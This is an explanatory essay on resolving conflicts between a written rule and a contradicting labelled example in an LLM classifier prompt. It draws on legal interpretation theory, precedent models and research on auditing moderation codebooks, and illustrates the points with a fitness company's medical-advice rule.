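A fitness company's prompt contains the rule "Flag any request for medical advice", but one of its examples labels "Is it safe to run with a sore knee?" as ALLOW. The label could be a mistake, an unstated exception, a clarification of "medical advice", or a later decision that replaces the rule. How the classifier interprets the example affects how it labels a new question, such as "Which stretches help a stiff back?"

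An employee may have picked the wrong label. This is more likely if the company has labelled other questions about sore joints FLAG, or if a second employee, shown the knee question alone, chooses FLAG. Without that label, only the rule text and the ibuprofen example are relevant to the stiff-back question, and they don't settle it.

The company may instead regard the knee question as medical advice but want the chatbot to answer it anyway, perhaps because runners ask it constantly. Treating these questions as medical elsewhere, for example by attaching a disclaimer to the answers, would be one sign of such an exception. Courts often read exceptions narrowly, on the theory that the general rule expresses the main policy. Under that approach, the exception covers running with a minor ache and little else, so the stiff-back question gets FLAG if it counts as medical advice.

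If the label is a clarification, the company uses "medical advice" to mean something like medication and diagnosis, and the stiff-back question gets ALLOW. The company's line of business supports this reading, since a fitness service is unlikely to want to turn away every customer who mentions an ache. Whether the label is a clarification or an exception can also affect how other rules apply. If another line of the prompt tells the chatbot not to save requests for medical advice in a customer's history, the chatbot could save the knee question under a clarification but not under an exception.

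Finally, the company may have written the rule in January, changed its mind in June, and added the example without editing the rule. Lawyers similarly hold that a later statute prevails over an earlier one it contradicts. Dates are the best evidence for this reading. The label has to be newer than the last edit to the rule, and other recent labels should show the same change. Policy prompts rarely include dates, so a model usually cannot check. If the ibuprofen label is also recent, the company has not abandoned the rule altogether. The most likely new policy is to answer questions about exercising with minor aches, which would make the stiff-back question ALLOW.

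### Teaching by words and teaching by example

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared the two ways of conveying a standard in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). One father tells his son before church, "Every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church." Another takes off his own hat at the door and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out which parts of the performance matter. He may wonder whether he must use the same hand, move at the same speed, or put his hat under the seat. He can answer most of these questions from common sense and his knowledge of what adults consider important on such occasions.

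Hart argues that legal theorists have gradually come to see much less difference between the two boys' positions than there seems to be. The first boy has words to pick out the relevant features for him, but general words have both plain cases, on which everyone agrees, and borderline cases, on which usage gives no answer. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover roller skates. In a borderline case, Hart writes, the rule's language seems "only to mark out an authoritative example", namely the plain case. The person deciding has to ask whether the new case is enough like the plain one in relevant respects, much as a judge does with a precedent, although the rule's words narrow down which features to consider.

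The stiff-back question is borderline in this sense. Even without the knee example, a reader would have to compare it with a plain request for medical advice, such as the ibuprofen question. The knee example adds a second comparison, on the other side. Hart argues that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but not remove it, because they are themselves general rules that need interpreting. The same would apply to a line an operator adds on how to interpret the examples.

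Hart also gives a reason to doubt that the operator always has an intention. People who write rules can't foresee every case, so their aims are partly indeterminate. Those who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet matters more than cars, but they haven't decided whether it matters more than a child's electric toy car, because they never thought of one. When the toy car appears, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite. All four readings depend on the company having had some view when it labelled the knee question, but it may have had none about stretches and stiff backs.

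### What a precedent settles

Treating the knee label as a precedent raises the question of how far it applies to other cases. Grant Lamond's *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005) argues that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons on a particular set of facts, rather than a rule that later courts have to apply. On this account, later courts must treat the decision as correct on those facts, but they can reach a different result when a new case contains a further relevant fact.

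In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), John Horty turned the idea of weighing reasons into a formal model. He kept a role for rules, since the rule of a case identifies the reason the court relied on. A later court can narrow that rule by adding a condition, as long as the narrower rule still gives the right result in the earlier case. Horty showed that narrowing rules in this way allows exactly the same decisions as his model based on reasons. The practical difference between Lamond's view and a rule view that permits narrowing is therefore smaller than it seems.

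Horty's model describes each case as a set of factors, each of which favours one side. Suppose that two factors in the knee question favour FLAG: it mentions a bodily complaint (c) and it asks whether something is safe (s). One factor, exercise (e), favours ALLOW. The company chose ALLOW, so its decision ranks the reasons:

{c, s} < {e}

Exercise outweighs a complaint and a safety concern together, so it also outweighs either one alone. A later decision is permissible only if the ranking it implies is consistent with those from earlier decisions.

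The table applies the knee decision to new questions. A request for a remedy (r) and the use of a drug (d) also favour FLAG.

| New question | For FLAG | For ALLOW | Effect of the knee decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it safe to run with a sore ankle?" | c, s | e | ALLOW required |
| "Is it safe to run in the rain?" | s | e | ALLOW required |
| "Which stretches help a stiff back?" | c, r | e | Open |
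| "Is it safe to run with a sore knee after taking ibuprofen?" | c, s, d | e | Open |
| "Why does my knee hurt at night?" | c | none | No bearing |

The stiff-back question is open because the company has never weighed a request for a remedy against exercise. It could choose FLAG, but only for a reason that includes the request for a remedy. If it chose FLAG just because the customer mentioned a complaint, it would rank {e} below {c}, which contradicts the knee decision. If the company doesn't think that asking for a remedy favours FLAG, the request isn't a factor and the knee decision requires ALLOW. Someone therefore has to supply the list of factors before the model can show what follows from it.

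Close cases make stronger precedents than easy ones. "How much ibuprofen can I take?" has no factor in favour of ALLOW, so the decision to flag it does not show whether drugs outweigh exercise. The precedents therefore don't determine the label for a question about how many antihistamines to take before a race, although the rule text clearly supports FLAG. If the company also labels the question about running after ibuprofen as FLAG because of the drug, that decision establishes that drugs outweigh exercise ({e} < {d}), and the antihistamine question must then get FLAG too.

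Horty takes the reason for a decision from the court's opinion, but a labelled example usually gives no reason. Suppose the mildness of the complaint (m) also favours ALLOW in the knee case. Without a stated reason, a cautious reader can infer only that exercise and mildness together outweigh the opposing factors, or {c, s} < {e, m}. The example then doesn't settle "Is it safe to run with a torn ligament?", because that complaint is not mild. If the company had written "because it is about exercise" next to the label, the ranking would be {c, s} < {e}, and the torn ligament question would have to get ALLOW. Stating a reason therefore makes an example settle more cases, possibly more than the company wanted.

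### Examples printed inside statutes

A labelled example in a policy prompt differs from most precedents because the operator places it in the same document as the rule. Some statutes also include examples alongside their rules. The codes that Britain introduced in nineteenth-century India contain "illustrations", short imaginary cases that show how a section applies.

A leading decision on such illustrations is *Mahomed Syedol Ariffin v Yeoh Ooi Gark* (1916), in which Lord Shaw gave the judgment of the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies. A moneylender in the Straits Settlements, a colony that included Singapore, had sued a borrower, who replied that he had been under age when he signed the mortgages. As proof, he relied on a family record in which his late father had written the son's date of birth.

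The colony's evidence law, modelled on India's, admitted a dead person's statement if it related to "the existence of any relationship by blood, marriage, or adoption". The section did not mention dates of birth, but in one of its illustrations the question is when A was born, and a letter from A's dead father announcing the birth on a given day is relevant evidence. The lower courts refused to admit the family record. They followed an English rule on hearsay and held that the illustration did not illustrate the section.

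The Privy Council reversed them. Lord Shaw held that courts must, if they can, accept an illustration as relevant and valuable in interpreting the text. Rejecting one because it seemed to contradict its section would be "the very last resort of construction". He then found a reading that avoided the contradiction. A person's relationship to their father begins at birth, so a statement about the date of birth relates to the existence of the relationship. The record was admissible, and the moneylender lost.

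The same approach would lead a reader of the fitness prompt to look for a meaning of "medical advice" that makes the knee label correct. "Medication and diagnosis" is such a meaning, so the approach favours the clarification reading and leaves the possibility of a mistake until last. Lord Shaw also warned against dismissing an illustration because it does not fit ideas from another legal system. A model that rejects the knee label because it does not fit the usual meaning of "medical advice" would make a similar error. However, the presumption depends partly on how carefully the illustrations were written. A legislature expressly supplied those in the evidence law as a guide to applying it, while an employee may have typed the company's examples in a few minutes.

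Australian legislatures have written different general rules about examples. Under section 15AD of the federal *Acts Interpretation Act 1901*, as it stood in December 2009, an example was not exhaustive, and if it was inconsistent with the provision, "the provision prevails". Parliament later replaced the second part of this rule. In the version in force in December 2024, an example is still not exhaustive, but it "may extend the operation of the provision". The table compares these versions with the rules in Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT). The ACT rules are given as summarised in a note to the ACT Parliamentary Counsel's *Statute Law Amendment Bill 2011*.

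| Jurisdiction | Can an example extend the provision? | Can it limit the provision? | If the two are inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2009 | Not stated | Not stated | The provision prevails |
| Australia, 2024 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Queensland | Yes | No | The provision prevails |
| Australian Capital Territory | Yes | No | Not stated in the note |

The most complete version is in Queensland's interpretation statute. Readers must first interpret the example and the provision in the context of each other and of the rest of the Act. The provision prevails only if the two are still inconsistent. The statute also contains an example that clarifies a provision. Under one section, a law that has not commenced "within 1 year of the assent day" commences automatically on the next day. If a law received assent on April 5, 1995, a reader might think the year could end on either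 April 4 or April 5, 1996. In the attached example, the law commences on April 6, so the year must end on April 5.

Under Queensland's rule, an example does not limit a provision, so readers cannot draw the inference behind the size principle. If the fitness company's only FLAG examples were about drug doses, a reader could not conclude that the policy covers only doses.

The knee example is harder to fit into this scheme because it is labelled ALLOW. If it illustrates the rule about flagging, it narrows that rule, and Queensland does not let an example limit a provision. But if the company had written its policy as a permission, "Answer questions about exercise," the same example would extend the permission to exercise with a sore knee, which Queensland allows. Either wording could express the company's policy, so the result should not depend on which one an employee chose. Section 15AA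 of Australia's federal Act has a more useful test for this case, which is to prefer the interpretation that best achieves the purpose of the Act being interpreted, even if that Act does not state its purpose.

American agencies also put examples in their regulations, and courts disagree about whether these examples are an independent source of law. Morse and Osofsky argue in *Regulating by Example* (2018) that they are. They say an example has the same legal status as the rest of the regulation by default, partly because the people it affects naturally treat it as law. They recommend interpreting examples by analogy, as courts interpret earlier cases, while also considering the wider regulations and the statute behind them. Under this view, neither the fitness company's rule nor its knee example would automatically override the other. A reader would compare the stiff-back question with both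 examples and ask which similarity matters for keeping the chatbot on the topic of exercise.

### People also drift towards similar cases

People who know similar cases do not always follow a rule, even if the rule is complete. In *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule*, Allen and Brooks (1991) taught participants a simple rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals into two categories. The rule settled every case. Participants practised on one set of animals and then sorted new ones.

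Some of the new animals closely resembled a practice animal from the same category, while others resembled one from the opposite category. People made more mistakes on the second kind, often putting the animal in the category of its lookalike. Practice with labelled cases had interfered with their use of a rule they knew and could apply.

This makes it harder to see the influence of similar examples as a defect unique to language models, but it doesn't justify that influence. In the experiment, the earlier animals added no information to the rule, so relying on them could only cause errors. In the fitness prompt, by contrast, the rule leaves "medical advice" undefined, and the label on the knee example may help clarify what it means.

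The experiment also suggests how some mistaken labels arise. An employee who has just marked 50 questions about exercise as ALLOW may mark the next question the same way, even if it asks about painkillers. Such errors would resemble the correct labels around them, so they would be harder to spot than random slips.

### What the laboratories tell models and operators

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source. In the 2025 versions, an operator's instructions take priority over a user's, and an instruction in a later message can replace an earlier one from the same source. This ranking does not help with the fitness prompt, because the rule and the examples come from the same operator in the same message. OpenAI also wants its models to consider both the literal wording of an instruction and the intention behind it, which permits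 any of the four readings.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an instruction that seems odd if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. If the operator seems not to have anticipated a situation, Claude should do what the operator would most plausibly want. This guidance counts against dismissing the knee label as a mistake, because a fitness company has an obvious reason to discuss running with a sore knee.

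Another part of the constitution could lead to the opposite result. When one operator instruction is more permissive and another more cautious, Anthropic prefers that Claude follow the cautious one. If a labelled example counts as an instruction, the knee question would get FLAG and the company's label would have no effect. The company is very unlikely to have wanted that when it added the example. Anthropic wrote this guidance mainly for an assistant deciding how to act, so applying it to a classifier's labels is an extrapolation.

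OpenAI and Anthropic leave it to operators to prevent disagreements between examples and rules, and neither gives a general procedure for reading an example that departs from its rule. In its prompting guide for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, OpenAI recommends that any important behaviour shown in the examples also appear in the rules. It also says that when instructions conflict, the model tends to follow the one nearer the end of the prompt. The open-weight models that Laddha and colleagues tested usually followed the first of two conflicting instructions in a message, so operators cannot assume that one order works for every model. Anthropic warns that recent Claude models pay close attention to the details of examples, and advises operators to make sure that these details match the behaviour they want.

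### The case for the rule

Frederick Schauer is the best-known defender of following rules even when they seem to give the wrong answer. In the preface to *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, he describes legal reasoning as "somewhat resistant to always doing the right thing in the particular case". He had developed the argument in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule is a generalisation, so it will sometimes cover a case that its purpose does not. But if a decision-maker sets the rule aside whenever its purpose seems to call for a different result, the rule no longer constrains the decision, and the result depends on how well that person judges purposes.

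Suppose the fitness company's rule clearly applies to 1,000 questions and gives the wrong label for 50 of them. A classifier that always follows the rule makes 50 errors. A second classifier departs from the rule when it predicts that the company would want it to. It corrects 40 of the 50 wrong labels but departs wrongly in 10 percent of the other 950 cases. It makes 10 + 95 = 105 errors, more than twice as many. To make fewer errors than the first classifier, it would have to depart wrongly in less than about 4 percent of those 950 cases.

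A written rule is also easier for other people to check. A manager can read and approve one sentence but may never notice what an example implies about other questions. If the company reviewed its rule carefully and an employee added the knee example on their own, the rule is better evidence of what the company wants.

This argument works best where the rule has a plain meaning. It supports FLAG for a question about a drug dose, even if one stray example suggests otherwise. It is much weaker on the stiff-back question because the rule's wording doesn't settle whether a stretch is medical advice. In that case, an answer described as a literal application of the rule may only reflect the meaning the model learned in training.

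Hart sees a drawback to fixed rules even when their wording is clear. People can make a rule more predictable by fixing the meaning of its terms in advance, but they then settle future cases "in the dark", before anyone has seen what is at stake. He thinks fixed rules work well when one feature nearly always outweighs the others, as killing does in criminal law. Questions about drug doses may be like this for the fitness company, which would rarely want to answer one. Questions about aches are different, because the right response varies with the complaint, the exercise and what the customer wants to know.

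### The case for the examples

An employee who labels the knee question is deciding an actual case for the company with the details in view, while someone writing a general rule has to imagine what customers might ask. If the company's aims are partly indeterminate until a concrete case comes up, as Hart argues, the label records a decision that the company had not yet made when it wrote the rule. Under a related legal principle, a specific provision prevails over a general one because whoever wrote the specific provision presumably had that situation in mind.

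An example that departs from the rule is also more informative than one that agrees with it. A company has little reason to include an example that repeats what everyone already understands. If it includes a surprising one, and mistakes are rare, it probably wants to change how people read the rule. Ignoring the example would waste its author's effort, which Lord Shaw wanted courts to avoid.

Chen and Zhang's Case Law Grounding study also offers some practical support, since binding precedents usually outperformed written guidelines. But that method can draw on several past decisions at once, which protects against a mistake in a way that a single knee label can't.

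If examples govern, each one also needs a limit on how far it extends. A classifier that allows every message resembling the knee question might allow the one about running after taking ibuprofen. In Horty's model, an example no longer settles a case that adds a new factor in favour of FLAG. The knee example would then settle the sore-ankle question and leave the rule to govern questions about drugs. The stiff-back question would still need a judgement about whether asking for a remedy matters.

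### The case for asking the operator

A reader who cannot determine which interpretation is right can still combine them. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Reading of the knee label | Probability of the reading | Chance that ALLOW is right for the stiff back |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 10% | 50% |
| Exception | 25% | 40% |
| Clarification | 55% | 95% |
| Replacement | 10% | 80% |

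Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a probability of about 75 percent that the stiff-back question should get ALLOW. FLAG may still be the better choice. If wrongly answering a medical question does the company 10 units of harm and wrongly declining a question about exercise does 1, the expected harm is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 units for ALLOW and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 units for FLAG. FLAG is better until the probability that ALLOW is correct exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent.

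With these costs, the classifier would flag every such question, although three times out of four the company would prefer to answer it. Asking the company could prevent this. If the employee's time to respond costs 20 units, asking about a single message costs more than it saves. But one response covers all similar messages, so asking is worthwhile once the company expects 27 or more of them.

Hart's argument gives a reason to ask the company beyond avoiding a few errors. If the company has never considered stretches for a stiff back, it has no intention for a model to discover, and any label the model gives is a new policy choice. The company bears the consequences of that choice and is better placed to make it. Asking is also useful when the four readings give the same label, because they may still differ on other questions.

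The main objection to asking the operator is that a customer is waiting for an answer. A classifier that can output only FLAG or ALLOW cannot ask, and a busy operator may not reply for days. The operator may also reply with another bare label and no reason. Asking "Should this question get ALLOW?" settles only one message, so it is more useful to ask whether "medical advice" covers exercise for minor aches, which would settle the knee and stiff-back questions and many that no customer has sent yet.

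## Finding and repairing disagreements between rules and examples

A classifier that can output only FLAG or ALLOW gives no sign that its rule and its examples disagree. The operator has to find the disagreements by testing the prompt and then decide whether to change the rule or the label.

### OpenAI's revision loop

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early way to find and repair these disagreements. Policy experts write a policy and use it to label a small number of examples, called a golden set. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the definitions and clarify the text. GPT-4 then labels the examples again, and the experts repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy.

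OpenAI said the technique cut the time to develop a policy from months to hours. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, the company found it less effective than experienced moderators but more effective than lightly trained ones.

Researchers later gave the model more of the work. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), a language model analyses discrepancies in the labelling of disease names in medical abstracts, reports their likely causes and updates the guidelines. In one version, a human expert updates them instead. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) tests revised guidelines on data not used in the revision. It warns that a revision can cause new errors and that there is no standard procedure for checking guidelines.

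OpenAI describes changing the policy text when GPT-4 and an expert label an example differently. But GPT-4 may have misapplied a rule that was already clear. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reading the disagreements, because the human label may be wrong, or the model may have returned an invalid answer or missed an exception stated in the prompt.

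### Deciding whether the rule, the label or the model is wrong

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, developed these checks into an audit with five steps:

1. A model labels a development sample using the codebook. The researchers look for a category with a clearly lower F1 than the others, or with a large gap between precision and recall.
2. They count which other categories the model confuses with it.
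3. They read five to ten of the affected documents and attribute the errors to a cause.
4. They rewrite only the entries whose wording caused the errors.
5. They compare the old and new codebooks on held-out documents, which played no part in the revision.

The third step requires the most judgement. The table shows the four possible causes.

| What the reviewer finds | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
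| The rule clearly supports the reference label | Model error | Leave the rule alone |
| The rule clearly supports the model's answer, or similar documents have different reference labels | Reference label | Record the problem and leave the rule alone |
| The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and a clarification would fix it | Codebook defect | Rewrite the entry |
| Only a new criterion could settle the case | Substantive question | Ask a domain expert |

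Tai and Li applied the audit to the Pakistani codebook that Halterman and Keith had used, with Llama-3.3-70B as the classifier. OTHER was the weakest category, with an F1 of 0.40, and the model labelled 30 percent of the reports in that category ASSASSINATION. Both entries were badly worded. OTHER was defined mostly as events that fitted no other category. The definition of ASSASSINATION required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended it to any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. Tai and Li gave OTHER its own conditions and limited the clarification to reports showing that someone had singled out the victim.

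On 1,045 held-out reports, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for OTHER and from 0.73 to 0.77 for RIOT, whose entry was unedited. The average over all twelve categories hardly changed, partly because some other categories did worse. Recall for GOV_ATTACK_ON_CIVILIANS, whose entry was also unedited, fell from 33 to 26 percent.

The model had already done poorly on that category in the development sample, and Tai and Li attributed the errors to the reference labels. They found near-identical reports with opposite labels. For example, the coders recorded an attack on civilians when police destroyed four hideouts of a militant commander, but an attack on combatants when helicopter gunships destroyed at least three militant hideouts. The model chose combatants for all six reports that Tai and Li print.

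The coders may have shared a convention that they never wrote down, which would make the labels less arbitrary than they look. The three reports labelled as attacks on combatants all describe air attacks, while the three labelled as attacks on civilians describe police or security forces demolishing buildings in ground operations. Six selected reports cannot establish such a convention, but another result supports it. A Mistral-7B model that Halterman and Keith had trained on the coders' labels found 70 percent of the category's cases in the development sample, while Llama with the codebook found 46 percent. The labels therefore seem to follow a pattern that a model can learn more easily from past decisions than from the written rules.

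Tai and Li's other codebook provides stronger evidence of unwritten conventions. It classifies statements about European Council summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or only describes what happened. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached about 0.43, so the original coders evidently knew some things that weren't in it.

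This codebook also contained a contradiction. One clause treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while the general guidance allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions. Tai and Li added a condition that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. On held-out statements, F1 for shared credit rose from 0.589 to 0.653, while F1 for the descriptive category fell from 0.623 to 0.605.

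### Testing a rule against its own paraphrase

An operator can also find unclear wording before anyone has labelled examples. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) do this in *CoPE* with a method they call Binocular Labeling. They write a policy and ask a language model to rephrase it as much as possible without changing its meaning. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 then labels the same posts under both versions. People review only the posts whose labels differ, decide which label is more faithful to the original policy, and revise the wording. The process stops when the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

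The fitness company could compare "Flag any request for medical advice" with "Flag messages asking for guidance about a health problem". If the model flags the stiff-back question only under the second version, the company knows it needs to define "medical advice".

Agreement between two versions does not prove that a policy is clear. If each version flags 100 posts and they have 90 in common, the F1 is 0.9, but 20 posts still get different labels. The same model also reads both versions, so it may misunderstand them in the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that independent readers apply consistently, but their stopping rule measures the consistency of one tool. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a panel of models to interpret the rules and revises those on which the models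 disagree. On 5,000 scenarios based on real chatbot conversations, the revisions significantly improved the panel's consistency. A whole panel is less likely to misread a rule in the same way, but its members may still agree on a meaning that the operator did not intend.

Chakrabarti and colleagues needed clear policies to train CoPE, a classifier with 9 billion weights that applies whatever policy an operator supplies. For each type of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive variants, and for some types they also made small changes to the definitions. Each training item combined a policy, a post and the label the policy required. The same post could be a violation in one item and acceptable in another, so a model that memorised which posts look harmful would often be wrong. They call this method Contradictory Example Training.

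The test used posts and policy variants that the model had not seen in training. The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech (external benchmark) | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

CoPE matched or outperformed GPT-4o on every test, but the developers wrote the policies and produced the reference labels for all of the tests except the external benchmark. The scores also do not measure how often CoPE correctly changes its answer when the same post comes with a contradictory policy, which would be the most direct test of the training method.

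In May 2026, Zentropi, the CoPE developers' company, published scores for the model's successor in *CoPE-B-A4B*. The new model has an average F1 of 0.81 on the company's own test set, compared with 0.80 for the original CoPE and 0.78 for GPT-5.4. On hate speech, GPT-5.4 scores highest, at 0.91, compared with 0.87 for the new model and 0.81 for the original.

### Auditing the fitness company's prompt

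The reassigned-definition audit by Mishra and colleagues shows which source of guidance a model tends to follow. An operator also needs to know where the rule and examples in its own prompt disagree, which it can find out in five steps:

1. Remove the examples from the prompt and have the model label each one from the rule text alone, using several paraphrases of the rule.
2. Run a batch of past messages with and without the examples, and note which predictions change.
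3. Flip one example's label, rerun the batch and count the changed predictions. Restore the label and repeat with the next example.
4. Write near-identical pairs of messages around the suspected boundary, and check whether the label changes where it should.
5. Repair the prompt and compare the old and new versions on messages that appear in neither prompt and played no part in the repair.

Suppose the fitness company's prompt now has six examples. The company uses ten paraphrases of its rule and a batch of 200 past messages. **All the results in this table and in the rest of the audit are invented.**

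| Example | Company's label | FLAG from the rule alone | Predictions changed by a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much ibuprofen can I take?" | FLAG | 10 of 10 | 2 |
| "Can I take two antihistamines before a race?" | FLAG | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| "Is it safe to run with a sore knee?" | ALLOW | 8 of 10 | 19 |
| "Can I take painkillers with a protein shake?" | ALLOW | 9 of 10 | 6 |
| "How long should I rest after a hard run?" | ALLOW | 1 of 10 | 1 |
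| "Which shoes are best for a marathon?" | ALLOW | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The rule alone usually gives FLAG for the knee and protein-shake questions, which the company has labelled ALLOW. The other four labels agree with the rule under nearly every paraphrase.

The model flags 46 of the 200 messages with the rule alone and 24 when the examples are added. All 22 changed predictions go from FLAG to ALLOW. Of these messages, 17 are questions about exercising with an ache and 5 are questions about medicines. The examples therefore narrow the rule in two ways, and the company may have intended only one of them.

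Flipping labels shows which examples are responsible. The company also needs a baseline, because small changes to a prompt can alter predictions. If reordering the examples changes two predictions, then one or two changed predictions after a label flip are weak evidence that the flipped example is responsible.

The position of an example can also distort this test. When Liu placed one corrective example last among eight, just before the input, accuracy went from 0 to 100 percent. The same example had no effect when placed first. Liu's models had no written rule to follow, but an operator should still repeat each flip with the examples in several orders. If a prompt has five near-identical examples about sore joints, flipping one may change nothing because the other four still support the old label, so the operator should also flip all five together.

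The company then tests variations on the knee question. The classifier allows a question about running with a sore ankle, as the company intended, but it also allows questions about running with a torn ligament and running with a sore knee after taking ibuprofen, which the company does not want. The knee label is affecting messages that the company did not have in mind.

The employee who wrote the two labels tells the manager that the protein-shake label was a mistake and the knee label was deliberate. The company changes the protein-shake label to FLAG and rewrites its rule: "Flag questions about medicines, diagnoses or injuries that may need treatment. Allow questions about exercising with minor aches." It keeps the knee example and adds the torn-ligament question, labelled FLAG.

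Finally, two employees label 300 new messages without seeing the classifier's predictions, then resolve any disagreements between their labels. The old prompt makes 21 mistakes and the new one makes 12. The new prompt corrects 13 of the old mistakes but introduces 4 others, which the company should read before adopting it. If the two prompts were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time.

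A small company may not have enough messages for a useful test. Tai and Li estimate that a revision must correct about eight documents, without creating new errors, for the improvement to be statistically detectable. If an error affects a share p of messages, the test therefore requires roughly 8/p messages, or 200 if the error affects 4 percent.

### Choosing a repair

When an example conflicts with a written rule, the right repair depends on the reason for the conflict. The company should correct the label if it is mistaken, define the term if the example clarifies it, write down an exception and its limits if the example is one, or update the rule if a newer decision has replaced it.

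Rewriting the rule is the most useful repair when the label reflects a convention that affects many messages. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a moderation model that labels "Are drugs necessarily a negative thing?" harmless. Under the operator's policy, rhetorical questions that challenge the case against a banned subject count as a risk. A model could hardly guess this convention, but retrieved guidance can supply it.

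A longer rule doesn't always help. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how models infer speakers' attributes from text, removed detailed rules and borderline cases from its prompts and kept the general definitions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then did considerably worse on five of nine labels, but three models did slightly better on the label "serious". The company should therefore also check labels it did not mean to affect.

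The order of the rule text may matter too. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) advises operators to describe similar but excluded content before the content a category includes. It gives no measurements, but the company can test the advice by swapping the two lists and counting changed predictions. The company should also review the old examples after any rewrite, since Mishra and colleagues found that examples with outdated labels can almost cancel the effect of a change in the definitions.

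Correcting a label is simple when the employee made a slip, but one slip may indicate others. The company should check labels that the same person assigned at about the same time.

The company could instead keep the knee example and add a reason, such as "ALLOW, because the complaint is minor and the question is about exercise". In the MultiNLI tests by Si and colleagues, explaining ambiguous examples worked about as well as naming the intended feature in an instruction (averages of 61 and 57 percent), though the model they tested is now obsolete.

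Explanations help less when they add nothing the model can use. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) describes explanations as supplying missing information or further specifying the task, but cites tasks where even thousands of them brought little improvement. The company should also check a label before asking a model to explain it. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that a model wrote better explanations when given the label, but that the improvement depended heavily on the label being correct.

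These experiments do not test the effect of attaching a reason to an example that contradicts a written rule. The fitness company could run a small test of this by comparing the knee example alone, the example with its reason, and the example with an irrelevant comment of the same length. If only the real reason makes the classifier allow a sore ankle and flag a torn ligament, the model is using the reason's content. The company could also put the same reason in the rule text to see whether it works better there.

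Removing the example makes sense if it has little effect or the company cannot decide what it means. The rule will then apply without it, so the company should check the affected messages before removing the example. If the company removed the knee example but kept its original rule, the classifier might again flag many of the questions about aches that the company wants to answer.

### Fitting the prompt to the test set

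Each of these repairs starts from cases that the classifier got wrong. An operator who keeps editing until those errors disappear may have fitted the prompt only to its test messages. Suppose the company tries 20 rewordings that make no real difference, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to help. If the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look like an improvement.

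One of Tai and Li's revisions failed in this way. After studying the errors of another model, Gemma, they wrote an extra clause about shared credit and then tried it on Llama. Llama's average F1 rose from 0.733 to 0.756 on the development sample, a gain small enough to be chance, but fell from 0.679 to 0.644 on held-out statements. On those same held-out statements, the clause raised Gemma's score for shared credit by 0.044. A clause that corrects one model's errors can therefore cause errors in another, so the company should repeat its audit when it changes models. Zentropi similarly tells its customers that policies tuned for the first CoPE may not suit the second.

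Held-out messages protect against this only if the company does not use them to choose repairs. Tai and Li decided on their revisions before looking at the held-out results, and required the same fault in the wording to recur in most of the documents they reviewed. If a company looks at its held-out errors and edits the prompt again, it needs new messages for the next test. Companies should also keep near-copies of their examples out of the test, because a model can label them correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

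A written rule is harder to overfit than a set of examples, because a short general rule has less room for special cases. With examples, an operator can add every misclassified message to the prompt with its correct label and get a perfect score on those messages without improving any other decision.

Held-out messages cannot reveal a mistake that the employees make consistently. Tai and Li acknowledge that their gains show only that a model reproduces the reference labels better, not that the new wording is right. They suggest having people who did not write the codebook apply the original and revised versions independently. The fitness company could ask two new employees to label the same messages, each using a different version of the rule, and have the manager review every message they label differently.
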